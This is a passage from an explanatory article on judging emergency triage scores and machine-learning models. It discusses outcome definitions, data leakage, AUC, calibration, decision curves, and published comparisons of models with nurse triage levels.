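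The two outcomes also had different predictors, and only level of consciousness appeared in both models. Age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature helped to predict death, while pulse and systolic blood pressure helped to predict the need for time-critical treatment.

I would not put much weight on the exact list of predictors, because the researchers might have found more with more patients. They had 2,437 for the death model and only 398 for the treatment model. A decision against resuscitation also does not mean that prompt antibiotics would be useless. But the gap between 79 survivors and 5 potentially preventable deaths is too large for these two objections to explain.

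### Counting time-critical treatment

One remedy is to count the treatments themselves, as Sax and colleagues did at Kaiser. The Swedish panel accepted 49 outcomes, many of them treatments such as opening a blocked heart artery, a massive blood transfusion, adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction and sugar for low blood sugar. This standard includes patients who recover quickly and go home. It can also separate the top two priority levels. The panel put a twisted testicle in the second because it needs surgery soon but not a resuscitation team.

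Treatment still reflects what doctors did, and they sometimes treat patients who turn out not to need it. Challen and colleagues did not judge whether treatments had helped, and they concede that the evidence for many of the treatments on their list is weak. Missed treatment is more worrying. If a doctor misses a stroke and never gives the clot-dissolving drug, the record contains no time-critical treatment, so a low triage level looks correct. Undertriage makes missed treatment more likely, because a patient who waits for hours may reach the doctor too late for the drug.

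Some researchers combine several standards. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (2017) describes a three-category standard, applied to almost 300,000 visits, that an expert panel built from multiple items on the grounds that no single item separates high from low urgency. A combined standard is still a proxy, but it is probably the best choice available if researchers also publish the results for each part.

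### How treatment hides risk

In the mid-1990s, a project on pneumonia exposed a further problem with any standard based on outcomes. The project aimed to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned a rule from the data that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

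The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana passed on another likely reason from doctors, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but nobody could inspect how it worked. The researchers assumed it had learned the asthma rule too and worried about what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had also learned the rule but let them correct it by changing one number.

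Caruana and colleagues later used a model whose parts can be examined one at a time to analyse 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The original team had not noticed the other two.

Suppose that 20 in 100 patients with asthma and pneumonia would die with ordinary care, and that intensive care cuts this to 5, while 11 in 100 other patients die. A model trained on these outcomes will give asthma patients a risk of 5%. That is a correct forecast under current practice, but a hospital that uses it to decide who can go home will send home patients whose risk without intensive care is 20%. Collecting more data from patients who got the same treatment won't help, because their death rate would also be 5%. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats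 this as a question of cause and effect, and recommends specifying that such a model predicts outcomes under the care that patients actually received.

Most triage scores are partly protected from this problem because they count intensive care itself as a bad outcome, so asthma patients who went there would have counted as high-risk. They aren't protected when treatment keeps people out of intensive care. A patient with sepsis who gets antibiotics early and recovers on a ward appears in the training data as low-risk. Johansson and colleagues note that this can also distort a test of triage, since effective treatment of sepsis can make a correct top-priority rating look wrong. Once a hospital uses a score, the score can also change the outcomes used to judge it.

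### One set of levels, several error rates

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the standard used. The researchers compared the ESI levels that nurses had recorded for 10,000 emergency visits with what happened later. The visits came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. The researchers decided beforehand which ESI levels would fit each outcome.

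| Later outcome | Levels that fit | Patients | Apparent undertriage | Apparent overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1–2 | 281 | 44 | 0 |
| Intensive care, 8 days or more | 1–2 | 159 | 17 | 0 |
| Intensive care, 7 days or less | 2–3 | 1,543 | 2 | 421 |
| Admission without intensive care | 3–4 | 8,017 | 4 | 4,371 |
| All | | 10,000 | 67 (0.67%) | 4,792 (47.92%) |

The scheme also counted level 4 or 5 as correct for patients who went home, but this category was empty because every visit in the sample ended in admission. The analysis therefore can't detect patients whom doctors sent home by mistake, or patients who got level 2 and left two hours later with nothing wrong. Only 41 of the 10,000 patients were at level 4 or 5.

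The 0.67% is low mainly because of how the scheme defines undertriage. Four-fifths of the patients were admitted without intensive care, and they could count as undertriaged only at level 5, which nurses gave to four people. The same nurses' decisions give much higher rates when calculated in other ways. Among the 440 patients who died or had a long stay in intensive care, 61 (13.9%) were at level 3. If the standard is any intensive care or death, and level 3 or a less urgent level counts as a miss, the table's underlying counts give 308 of 1,983 patients, or 15.5%.

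The overtriage figure is no more reliable. It includes 421 level 1 patients who spent a week or less in intensive care, so someone who arrived in septic shock and recovered after three days there would count as a triage error.

Heerschap and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and warn against reading the results as a direct check on triage. A nurse judges how the patient looks on arrival and what care the patient will probably need, whereas the outcome comes after tests and treatment. A patient with stroke symptoms should get an urgent level even if doctors then rule out a stroke and send the patient home. Outcomes also depend on how the disease progresses and on local practice, as a patient who goes to intensive care in one hospital might stay on a well-monitored ward in another.

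Their caution also applies to the 44 deaths at level 3. Some of those patients may have shown warning signs that the nurse missed, and others may have deteriorated days later from something nobody could have detected at triage.

### How long to wait for the outcome

That uncertainty grows with the time between triage and the outcome. *Development and External Validation of a High-Precision Model for Predicting ICU Admission* (2025) counted intensive care or death within 6 hours of arrival. Bonadia and colleagues allowed 24 hours, Challen and colleagues allowed seven days, and Heerschap and colleagues classified patients by their whole stay.

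A short window keeps the outcome close to the patient's condition on arrival, but crowding can delay outcomes until after the window closes. Someone who needs intensive care and waits eight hours for a bed has no recorded outcome at six hours, so the model learns to rate similar patients as safe. A long window can include events unrelated to the patient's condition on arrival. A patient who comes in with a broken hip and catches a fatal pneumonia on the ward nine days later would count as a missed emergency. Challen and colleagues chose seven days to give illnesses time to show themselves while limiting the influence of chronic disease and of harm from hospital care. The Swedish panel accepted outcomes only if they occurred in the emergency department or directly from it.

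The outcome rate depends on the window, but also on which patients a study excludes and whom the hospital puts in intensive care, which varies between hospitals. In the Boston data behind the six-hour model, 3.4% of visits ended in intensive care or death within the window. In Rome the figure was 1.17%, even though the window was four times as long. Bonadia and colleagues had excluded trauma patients, anyone who died or reached intensive care in the first hour, and patients with certain heart attacks and strokes whom hospital rules send to intensive care automatically. Readers therefore need to know the outcome, the window and the exclusions to interpret a risk of 3%.

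Hospital records also tend not to show what happens to patients after discharge. If a patient goes home and dies the next day, the record may show a good outcome. Challen and colleagues cite rates of 30 to 50 such early deaths per 100,000 discharges. These deaths are few compared with deaths in hospital, but some of them involve the mistakes that a triage score most needs to catch.

### Facts entered after triage

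Even with a sound outcome and a sensible time window, a test can be misleading if the model uses information that did not exist when the nurse chose the triage level. This problem, called leakage, makes the model look more accurate than it will be in use, when that information is not yet available.

Leakage, in which a model uses information that would not be available at the time of prediction, is common. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that used the MIMIC databases to predict outcomes of the same hospital stay. In 37 of them, the models used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalized only after discharge. Such codes, for example one for septic shock, can largely reveal the outcome being predicted.

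Developers can easily overlook a model's use of information that would not be available at the time of prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. When its developers audited an earlier version, they found that it had been using each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. They removed this variable and replaced all their published results.

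Written notes are harder to clean. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that a note may mention a decision before anyone formally carries it out. A line such as "will need a unit bed" can reveal the outcome even when its timestamp is early enough for the note to be included. Deleting obvious phrases removes only some of these clues, because staff at different hospitals word them differently.

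For triage, the cutoff for input data has to be very early. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) presents a test that is designed to avoid leakage and allows information from the first hour after arrival. An hour is a strict limit for most hospital predictions, but the triage nurse has usually finished within minutes. One version of the test also includes laboratory results, and accuracy with those results is little evidence of how well a score would work at the front desk.

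The six-hour model has a related problem, because its inputs include the acuity level that staff already assigned. That level is available early, so a hospital could use such a model to recheck patients in the waiting room, but the model can't help the nurse choose the level.

The remedy in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* is to reconstruct the record as staff could see it at the moment of prediction and leave out anything added later. This requires a time for every entry. Vital signs and laboratory results usually have one, but the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV do not, so the developers of the intensive care model left them out. A list of medical problems needs the same care, because one exported years later may include an illness that doctors discovered during the visit whose outcome the model predicts.

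## How accuracy is measured and what the numbers hide

Most studies of triage scores lead with the AUC, which measures how well a score ranks patients. But a hospital acts on patients whose scores pass a threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how many ill patients that threshold will miss or how many other patients it will flag. Those numbers also depend on how common the outcome is and on whether the predicted risks are accurate.

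### Ten thousand visits

A hypothetical emergency department has 10,000 visits, and in 200 of them (2%) the patient has a critical-care outcome. The department's score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Critical-care outcome | No critical-care outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 |

The score flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and misses 40. It also falsely flags 980 of the other 9,800 patients, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which here is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Six out of seven flags are therefore false, although a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% sound good. Nurses do no better on this measure. In the Kaiser data, 11% of the patients they put at level 1 or 2 needed a critical intervention.

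The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence, the share of all patients who have the outcome, has a large effect on some accuracy measures, so the same score can produce different results in departments with more or fewer critically ill patients.

| Prevalence | Found | Missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
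|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14.0% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 950 | 29.6% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 900 | 47.1% |

When the outcome is rarer, a score produces fewer correct flags but about as many false ones, because nearly all patients are in the group without the outcome either way. A hospital where 1% of patients need critical care can therefore expect a lower positive predictive value than a study reports from a hospital where 5% do.

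Overall accuracy, the share of patients the score classifies correctly, is close to useless for rare outcomes. The invented score classifies 89.8% of patients correctly, while a score that never flagged anyone would reach 98%.

### What the AUC counts

To calculate an AUC, researchers pair every patient who had the outcome with every patient who didn't. The 10,000 visits give 200 × 9,800 pairs, or 1.96 million. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score, with half credit for ties:

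AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold.

If the scores of ill and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the invented score has an AUC of about 0.93. Suppose its threshold so far was a predicted risk of 3%. On the same assumption, other thresholds would give roughly these results:

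| Threshold | Found | Missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 184 | 16 | 2,280 | 7% |
| 3% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 146 | 54 | 645 | 18% |
| 10% | 121 | 79 | 308 | 28% |

The AUC is 0.93 in every row. A hospital that knows only the AUC can't tell whether it will miss 16 patients or 79. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines 32 measures of accuracy and recommends reporting the AUC, but stresses that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful.

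### When 5% does not mean 5%

Van Calster and colleagues also point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. If the invented score did this, a patient with a true risk of 50% would have a predicted risk of 0.5%, and a 3% threshold would flag nobody.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. The crudest check compares averages. If the score predicts an average risk of 4% and only 2% of patients have the outcome, it overestimates risk. A fuller check fits this equation to the data:

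log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The odds of a risk p are p/(1 − p). The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. For example, if the model predicts twice the true odds for every patient, the intercept is −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half.

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which often happens when a model has been fitted to chance patterns in its training data. In a department where the slope is 0.5 and predictions of 2% are correct, patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of about 7%, and those with a predicted risk of 0.2% have an actual risk of about 0.6%.

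Both numbers can look fine while the model is wrong in some range of risks, so Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, also recommend plotting predicted risk against observed frequency. A well-calibrated model's curve stays close to the diagonal. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. At a prevalence of 2%, that takes 10,000 visits.

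Poor calibration changes how many patients a fixed threshold flags. If the invented score doubled every patient's odds, a threshold of 3% would act like one of 1.5%, and false flags would rise from 980 to about 1,720. If the score halved the odds, it would miss about 59 patients instead of 40. The AUC would still be 0.93 in both cases.

In *Prediction of Critical Care Outcome for Adult Patients Presenting to Emergency Department*, a study from a Seoul teaching hospital, Yun, Choi and Park (2021) used 80,433 adult visits to train and test two models on the same triage information. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.861 and the neural network 0.833, which suggests that the network was only a little worse. To catch 85% of the patients who went to intensive care or died, the researchers set the cutoff at a predicted risk of 3.6% for the trees and 44.4% for the network. Only 10% of the patients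 whom the network put above 44.4% had one of these outcomes. A hospital that trusted the network's percentages and flagged everyone above 5% would have flagged far more patients than it intended.

Yun and colleagues deserve credit for checking calibration, which they note earlier triage studies rarely did. They relied partly on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which the boosted trees passed. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this test because it doesn't show the size or direction of any miscalibration and can easily miss it. Yun and colleagues also published a calibration plot, which is more informative.

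### Putting a price on false flags

Lowering a threshold finds more ill patients and creates more false flags. To decide whether the exchange is worthwhile, someone has to say how many false flags are acceptable for each extra patient found. Net benefit builds that judgement into the measure:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP the number of false flags, n the number of visits and p the threshold. The last term is the weight given to a false flag. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four.

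At a threshold of 3%, the odds are 3 to 97, so a false flag costs about one thirty-second of what a found patient is worth. For the invented department:

Net benefit = 160/10,000 − (980/10,000) × 0.03/0.97 = 0.0130

That is a net benefit of 130 per 10,000 visits, the same as for a score that found 130 ill patients and raised no false flags. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that a perfect model's net benefit equals the share of patients with the outcome, so the highest possible value here is 200.

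| Threshold | Acceptable false flags per patient found | Net benefit of the score per 10,000 visits | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 161 | 101 |
| 3% | 32 | 130 | −103 |
| 5% | 19 | 112 | −316 |
| 10% | 9 | 87 | −889 |

Net benefit also depends on prevalence. If 1% of patients had the outcome and the score kept its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, its net benefit at the 3% threshold would fall from 130 to 49.

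A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the threshold axis "preference", because the right threshold depends on how someone weighs missed patients against false flags. In an emergency department, the harm from a false flag also depends on how many people are waiting for the same bed. On a quiet morning, a hospital might reasonably accept 32 false flags for each patient found, but far fewer on a crowded evening.

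### The first large comparisons

Two retrospective studies became models for later work in this field. In *Validation of deep-learning-based triage and acuity score using a large national dataset*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2018) used records from 151 Korean emergency departments. They trained a small neural network on about 9 million adult visits from 2014 to mid-2016 and tested it on nearly 2 million from the following six months. Its inputs were age, sex, complaint, time since symptoms began, mode of arrival, injury, vital signs and level of consciousness.

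The network's AUC for death in hospital was 0.935, against 0.785 for the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale. For critical care it was 0.894 against 0.797. Kwon and colleagues gave results at only one threshold, for deaths. At the Korean scale's sensitivity of 49%, 24% of the patients flagged by the network died, compared with 8% of those flagged by the scale.

The study reported no specificity, but its figures imply about 98% for the network and 92% for the scale. In 10,000 visits with 141 deaths, each method would flag 69 of the patients who died, but the scale would flag about 860 patients in total and the network about 290. This comparison is better evidence than the AUC because it shows how many patients each method has to flag to identify the same number of deaths. It doesn't cover urgent patients who survive, and the study gives no such comparison for critical care.

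Kwon and colleagues also argued that the AUC is a poor guide when outcomes are rare, because large numbers of false flags barely change the specificity. They preferred the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, on which the network scored 0.264 and the Korean scale 0.192. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure because it changes with prevalence, leaves out the patients whom a model correctly does not flag, and has no clear meaning. The concern about false flags is valid, but reporting the positive predictive value at a realistic threshold addresses it more directly.

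The second study, *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019), used a national survey of US emergency departments from 2007 to 2015. Of the 135,470 adult visits it covered, 2.1% ended in intensive care or death in hospital. The researchers trained four models on 70% of the visits and tested them on the remaining 40,641. For comparison, they counted patients at ESI level 1 or 2 as flagged.

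| | ESI level 1 or 2 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Patients flagged | 5,814 | 10,298 |
| Critically ill patients found | 409 | 657 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 414 | 166 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 86% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 7% | 6% |

The network found 248 more critically ill patients than the ESI and raised 4,236 more false flags, or about 17 for each extra patient found. That is worthwhile for a hospital that would accept 32 false flags per extra patient, but not for one that would accept only nine. The network's flags have a higher net benefit than the ESI's only if the risk threshold is below about 5.5%.

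The network may still be useful at higher thresholds. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would flag fewer patients, and Raita and colleagues' decision curves, which adjust the flags to each threshold, show a higher net benefit for all four models than for the ESI at every threshold shown. But the 80% sensitivity they report was measured at a setting that flags a quarter of all patients, whereas nurses had put only 14% at ESI level 1 or 2.

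The results by level are more useful for a triage nurse. Nurses had put 331 of the critically ill patients at level 3, and the network found 255 of them by flagging 5,698 of the 19,700 patients at that level. But it missed 69 critically ill patients whom nurses had put at level 1 or 2. If a hospital kept the nurses' flags and added the network's, it would find 726 of the 823 critically ill patients and flag a third of all its patients.

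Some of the advantage over the ESI may come from the data. The researchers identified patients' other illnesses from diagnosis codes, some of which staff may have entered after triage. The researchers also left out about a third of the adult visits in the survey, mostly because information was missing.

Lasso regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, adds up weighted entries from the record and reached an AUC of 0.84. It therefore achieved most of the neural network's improvement over the ESI's 0.74.

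### Five levels against a continuous score

Part of the gap between the ESI and any model comes from how the AUC treats ties. The ESI gives each patient one of five values, so many pairs of patients tie, and the AUC gives each tie only half credit. A model's percentages almost never tie.

The test-set counts that Raita and colleagues published give about 32.8 million pairs, each matching a critically ill patient with one who was not. The ESI ranked 60% of these pairs correctly and 13% wrongly, and the other 27% were ties. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of 0.73, close to the published 0.74. Nearly three-quarters of the ties were between two level 3 patients.

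When the ESI put two patients at different levels, it was right 82% of the time. If it had ranked the tied pairs equally well, its AUC would have been 0.82, which would remove about two-thirds of the network's lead. The tied pairs are probably harder to rank, so this figure overstates what nurses could achieve with more levels. Still, much of the reported difference reflects the number of values each score can take rather than mistakes about who was sicker.

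The same counts show that a tool can beat the ESI on AUC without making level 2 any safer. If a tool left every patient at the nurse's level but ranked the patients within each level perfectly by risk, the AUC would rise from 0.73 to 0.87, slightly above the neural network's. Levels 1 and 2 would still contain the same 5,814 patients, and the same 414 critically ill patients would still be at level 3 or below.

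Real models don't order patients perfectly, but they can gain AUC in the same way. Telling a patient with a 0.1% risk from one with a 1% risk counts as much as telling a patient with a 1% risk from one with a 10% risk, although neither patient in the first pair is likely to get the next free bed. Two models can also have equal AUCs when one is better at ranking the sickest patients and the other is better at ranking the healthiest.

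Ordering patients within level 3 would be useful if staff used the order to decide whom to see next. If the software converts the score back into five levels and shows only the level, patients within a level are tied again and that benefit is lost. A fair test would restrict the score to five levels too, as TriageGO's developers did in their first comparison with the ESI. Another would use the score to flag as many patients as nurses put at levels 1 and 2, then count how many critically ill patients each method finds.

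### An AUC of 0.937 that misses four in ten

Later models also used the nurse's written notes. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning and natural language processing in triage*, studied 172,101 visits by uninjured adults to a teaching hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. They recorded which words appeared in the Chinese and English notes and combined this with vital signs and other entries. Their main outcome was death in the emergency department or direct admission to intensive care, which occurred in 3.7% of visits.

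The best of their six models on this outcome had an AUC of 0.937, a sensitivity of 58.9% and a positive predictive value of 42.5%. In 10,000 visits, it would flag about 220 of 373 critically ill patients, miss 153 and raise about 300 false flags. The invented score has almost the same AUC but a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of only 14%, mainly because it uses a different threshold.

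Chang and colleagues had the software assign each patient to the most likely of three outcomes: discharge, admission to an ordinary ward, or a combined category of intensive care or death. A patient with a 50% chance of going to a ward and a 35% chance of needing intensive care would count as a ward patient. This is a reasonable way to predict where patients will end up, but it is poorly suited to triage because nobody would leave a patient with a 35% risk of intensive care in the waiting room.

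A model that used only the nurse's triage level had the highest overall accuracy in the comparison (96.2%) and a respectable AUC of 0.858, but its sensitivity was zero. It never predicted the critical outcome, death or admission to intensive care, because even at level 1 fewer patients had that outcome (35.8%) than went to a ward or another hospital (51.4%).

The researchers chose a random forest with an AUC of 0.926 for further work because it was better calibrated than the three boosting models with the highest AUCs, which clearly overestimated risk. Adding the notes to the other entries improved the random forest modestly, raising its AUC from 0.906 to 0.926 and its sensitivity from 56.1% to 59.1%.

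The researchers then tried different thresholds for the main outcome. These are the results per 250 visits, of which nine or ten would involve a critically ill patient:

| Threshold | Critically ill patients found | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 35 |
| 6% | 8 | 25 |
| 10% | 7 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 |

The Taiwanese researchers labelled 4% the optimal threshold because it maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this index treats the two rates as equally important, which in effect sets the threshold at the prevalence of the outcome. Here the prevalence was 3.7%, close to the chosen threshold. A hospital willing to accept nine false flags per patient found would do better with the 10% threshold. If nine false flags offset one patient found, the 35 in the first row offset almost four of the eight patients found,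 while the 15 in the third row offset fewer than two of the seven.

Chang and colleagues also asked emergency physicians at the hospital to predict the results for 625 of the patients from the triage record alone. The physicians identified 55.0% of the critically ill patients, with a positive predictive value of 26.8%. The models identified slightly more of these patients with fewer false alarms, but a sample of 625 would include only about two dozen critically ill patients, and the physicians never saw them in person. The models' inputs also included the nurse's triage level and whether the patient needed a bed, so their predictions depended partly on a nurse's judgement.

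### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) combined results from several studies. The review included 27 studies of various kinds of digital triage, published from 2010 to 2025. Only four measured in a comparable way how well a model predicted critical care or deterioration in adults.

| Study | Model's AUC | Triage scale's AUC |
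|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, 2018 | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| Raita and colleagues, 2019 | 0.860 | 0.740 |
| Yu and colleagues, 2020 | 0.876 | 0.768 |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | 0.861 | 0.796 |

The models' pooled AUC was 0.874, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.845 to 0.898, which describes the uncertainty about the average. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC would fall in a new setting, ran from 0.803 to 0.922. It is wider because it also allows for real differences between settings, and four studies are very few for estimating those differences. At the bottom of that range, a model would perform barely better than the Korean scale did in two of these studies.

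The four studies date from 2018 to 2021, so the pooled figure describes an early generation of models. It includes neither the Taiwanese model nor any large language model. The models did better than nurses in all four studies, by 0.065 to 0.120, but Ashour and colleagues could not pool these differences because the studies left out the necessary statistics. All four compared a continuous score with a five-level scale, so the problem of ties affects them all.

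The review found that studies often reported calibration and threshold results incompletely. It rated the risk of bias as high in six of the 14 prediction studies it assessed, unclear in seven and low in one, mainly because of how researchers had analysed their data. Ashour and colleagues conclude that the AUC doesn't establish that a model is better at the thresholds hospitals would use.

### Testing the projection

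The review nevertheless estimates that, at a threshold, models might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits and add 45 to 120 false escalations. If the two low figures go together and the two high figures do too, that is between three and four false escalations for each extra patient found, a ratio almost any hospital would accept.

The calculation multiplies each study's sensitivity by the number of patients with the outcome, and its specificity by the number without, as in the invented department. Ashour and colleagues list Raita's and Yun's studies among the sources for this modelling. Both studies report full counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation by comparing the model's flags with the top two triage levels.

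| | Fewer missed cases per 10,000 visits | More false flags per 10,000 visits | False flags per extra patient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review's projection | 12 to 38 | 45 to 120 | 3 to 4 |
| Raita and colleagues, neural network | 61 | 1,042 | 17 |
| Yun and colleagues, boosted trees | 91 | 1,355 | 15 |

The models in these two studies found more of the missed patients than projected, but they also added about ten times as many false flags. At a prevalence of 2.5%, the review's base case for its subgroup estimates, the projection would require sensitivity to rise by 5 to 15 percentage points while specificity fell by about one. In Raita's study, sensitivity rose by 30 points and specificity fell by 10 or 11. In Yun's, sensitivity rose by 20 and specificity fell by 14.

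Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, the review's researchers typically assumed a prevalence of 5% to 10% and called this conservative. Prevalence was 2.1% in Raita's national US sample and 1.17% within 24 hours at the Rome hospital. Per 10,000 visits, a five-point gain in sensitivity finds 10 more patients at a prevalence of 2% and 50 more at 10%, while each one-point loss of specificity adds 98 false flags at 2% and 90 at 10%. Assuming a high prevalence therefore makes trading specificity for sensitivity look better.

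A stricter threshold might bring a model closer to the projection, and Kwon's result for deaths suggests that large reductions in false flags are possible. Ashour and colleagues call the projected figures illustrative, and a hospital shouldn't rely on them to plan its staffing. With 200 visits a day, the top of the projected range would mean two or three extra false flags a day, while the thresholds in Raita's and Yun's studies would mean 21 to 27.

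## When the score flags a patient who looks well

The invented 71-year-old with a cough had a predicted critical-care risk of 5.2%, enough for the software to recommend level 2. Suppose he is chatting with his wife at the triage desk, his colour is good, and the nurse would have chosen level 3. Either he has a serious illness that doesn't show yet or the flag is false, and the nurse can't tell which by looking at him.

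### Hidden illness and false flags

Early sepsis is a common worry because the heart and breathing speed up while blood pressure holds, so a patient can seem merely tired a few hours before collapsing. A heart attack can also come without chest pain. In the opinion article *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Luo and Lu (2026) point out that women with heart attacks often report fatigue, nausea or jaw pain.

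Older people are especially hard to judge. Karakoumis, Nickel and colleagues (2015) write in *Emergency Presentations With Nonspecific Complaints* that up to 20% of older patients arrive with vague complaints such as weakness or exhaustion. Earlier studies they cite found an acute disorder in 51 to 59% of patients with such complaints.

At the University Hospital in Basel, physicians rated how ill each patient looked before anyone took a history. *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* (Bingisser, Baerlocher and colleagues, 2020) lists the 17 patients who died within 30 days although they had looked well or only slightly ill, or had a low-urgency ESI level. All 17 were at least 68 years old. A 70-year-old man who came in with dizziness had pneumonia in both lungs and septic shock. A 90-year-old man who came in after a minor fall turned out to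 have a heart attack and pneumonia, and a 79-year-old woman with a nosebleed had a kidney abscess.

A model can raise false flags even when it is working correctly. If 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 5% and the model predicts exactly 5% for all of them, a threshold of 3% flags everyone, and about 950 of those flags will be false.

### What looking well is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change an estimate of risk. It is the share of patients with the outcome who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the outcome who have it. Suppose 18% of critically ill patients look well on arrival, as do 60% of other patients. The likelihood ratio for looking well is then 0.18/0.60, or 0.3.

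Odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the invented department, 14% of flagged patients have a critical-care outcome, or odds of 0.163. Multiplying those odds by 0.3 gives 0.049, or a risk of about 4.7%. That is about a third of the original risk but more than twice the department's base rate of 2%.

The same assumptions divide the department's 10,000 visits into four groups:

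| | Looks well | Looks ill |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 of 617 critically ill (4.7%) | 131 of 523 (25%) |
| Not flagged | 7 of 5,299 (0.14%) | 33 of 3,561 (0.9%) |

The base rate is a slightly unfair comparison because it includes people who look ill. Among all patients who look well, flagged or not, the risk is 0.6%, and those who are flagged have almost eight times that risk. On these numbers, a flagged patient who looks well is about five times as likely to be critically ill as an unflagged patient who looks ill.

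The 14% is an average over all flagged patients, so a nurse who can see the individual prediction should start from that instead. The 71-year-old's predicted risk of 5.2% falls to 1.6% if he looks well, while a predicted risk of 40% falls only to 17%. A recommended level of 2 could correspond to either predicted risk.

### Studies of the first impression

The ratio of 0.3 is only an illustration, but several studies have measured how well first impressions predict outcomes. Bingisser and colleagues studied 6,859 patients who arrived during three periods of about three weeks each between 2013 and 2017. A physician took a few seconds to answer "How ill does this patient look?" on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the answers to five levels. The two healthiest-looking levels held 62% of patients, including 60 of the 409 who went to intensive care, intermediate care or a stroke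 unit, and 17 of the 159 who died within 30 days. These counts give likelihood ratios of 0.23 for admission to one of these units and 0.17 for death, so 0.3 would be a little cautious for this hospital.

*A simple clinical assessment is superior to systematic triage* (Iversen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared quick judgements by Danish phlebotomists, the staff who draw blood, with the formal triage levels that nurses had assigned, over 6,383 visits. Both groups sorted patients into four colours. Patients in the phlebotomists' most urgent colour had about 129 times the death rate of those in the least urgent over the next 48 hours, compared with 31 times for the nurses' system. The 129 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 38 to 437. An earlier report on the same patients, *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality*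 (Iversen, Forberg and colleagues, 2015), gives AUCs for death within 30 days of 0.73 for the phlebotomists and 0.62 for formal triage.

That doesn't make phlebotomists better at triage, because anyone can see that a patient is very old and frail, and frail people die more often whether or not they needed a doctor in the next ten minutes. The Danish results are also less reassuring about patients who look well. The two less urgent colours covered 82% of patients, and being in either had a likelihood ratio for death of about 0.56, which only roughly halves the odds.

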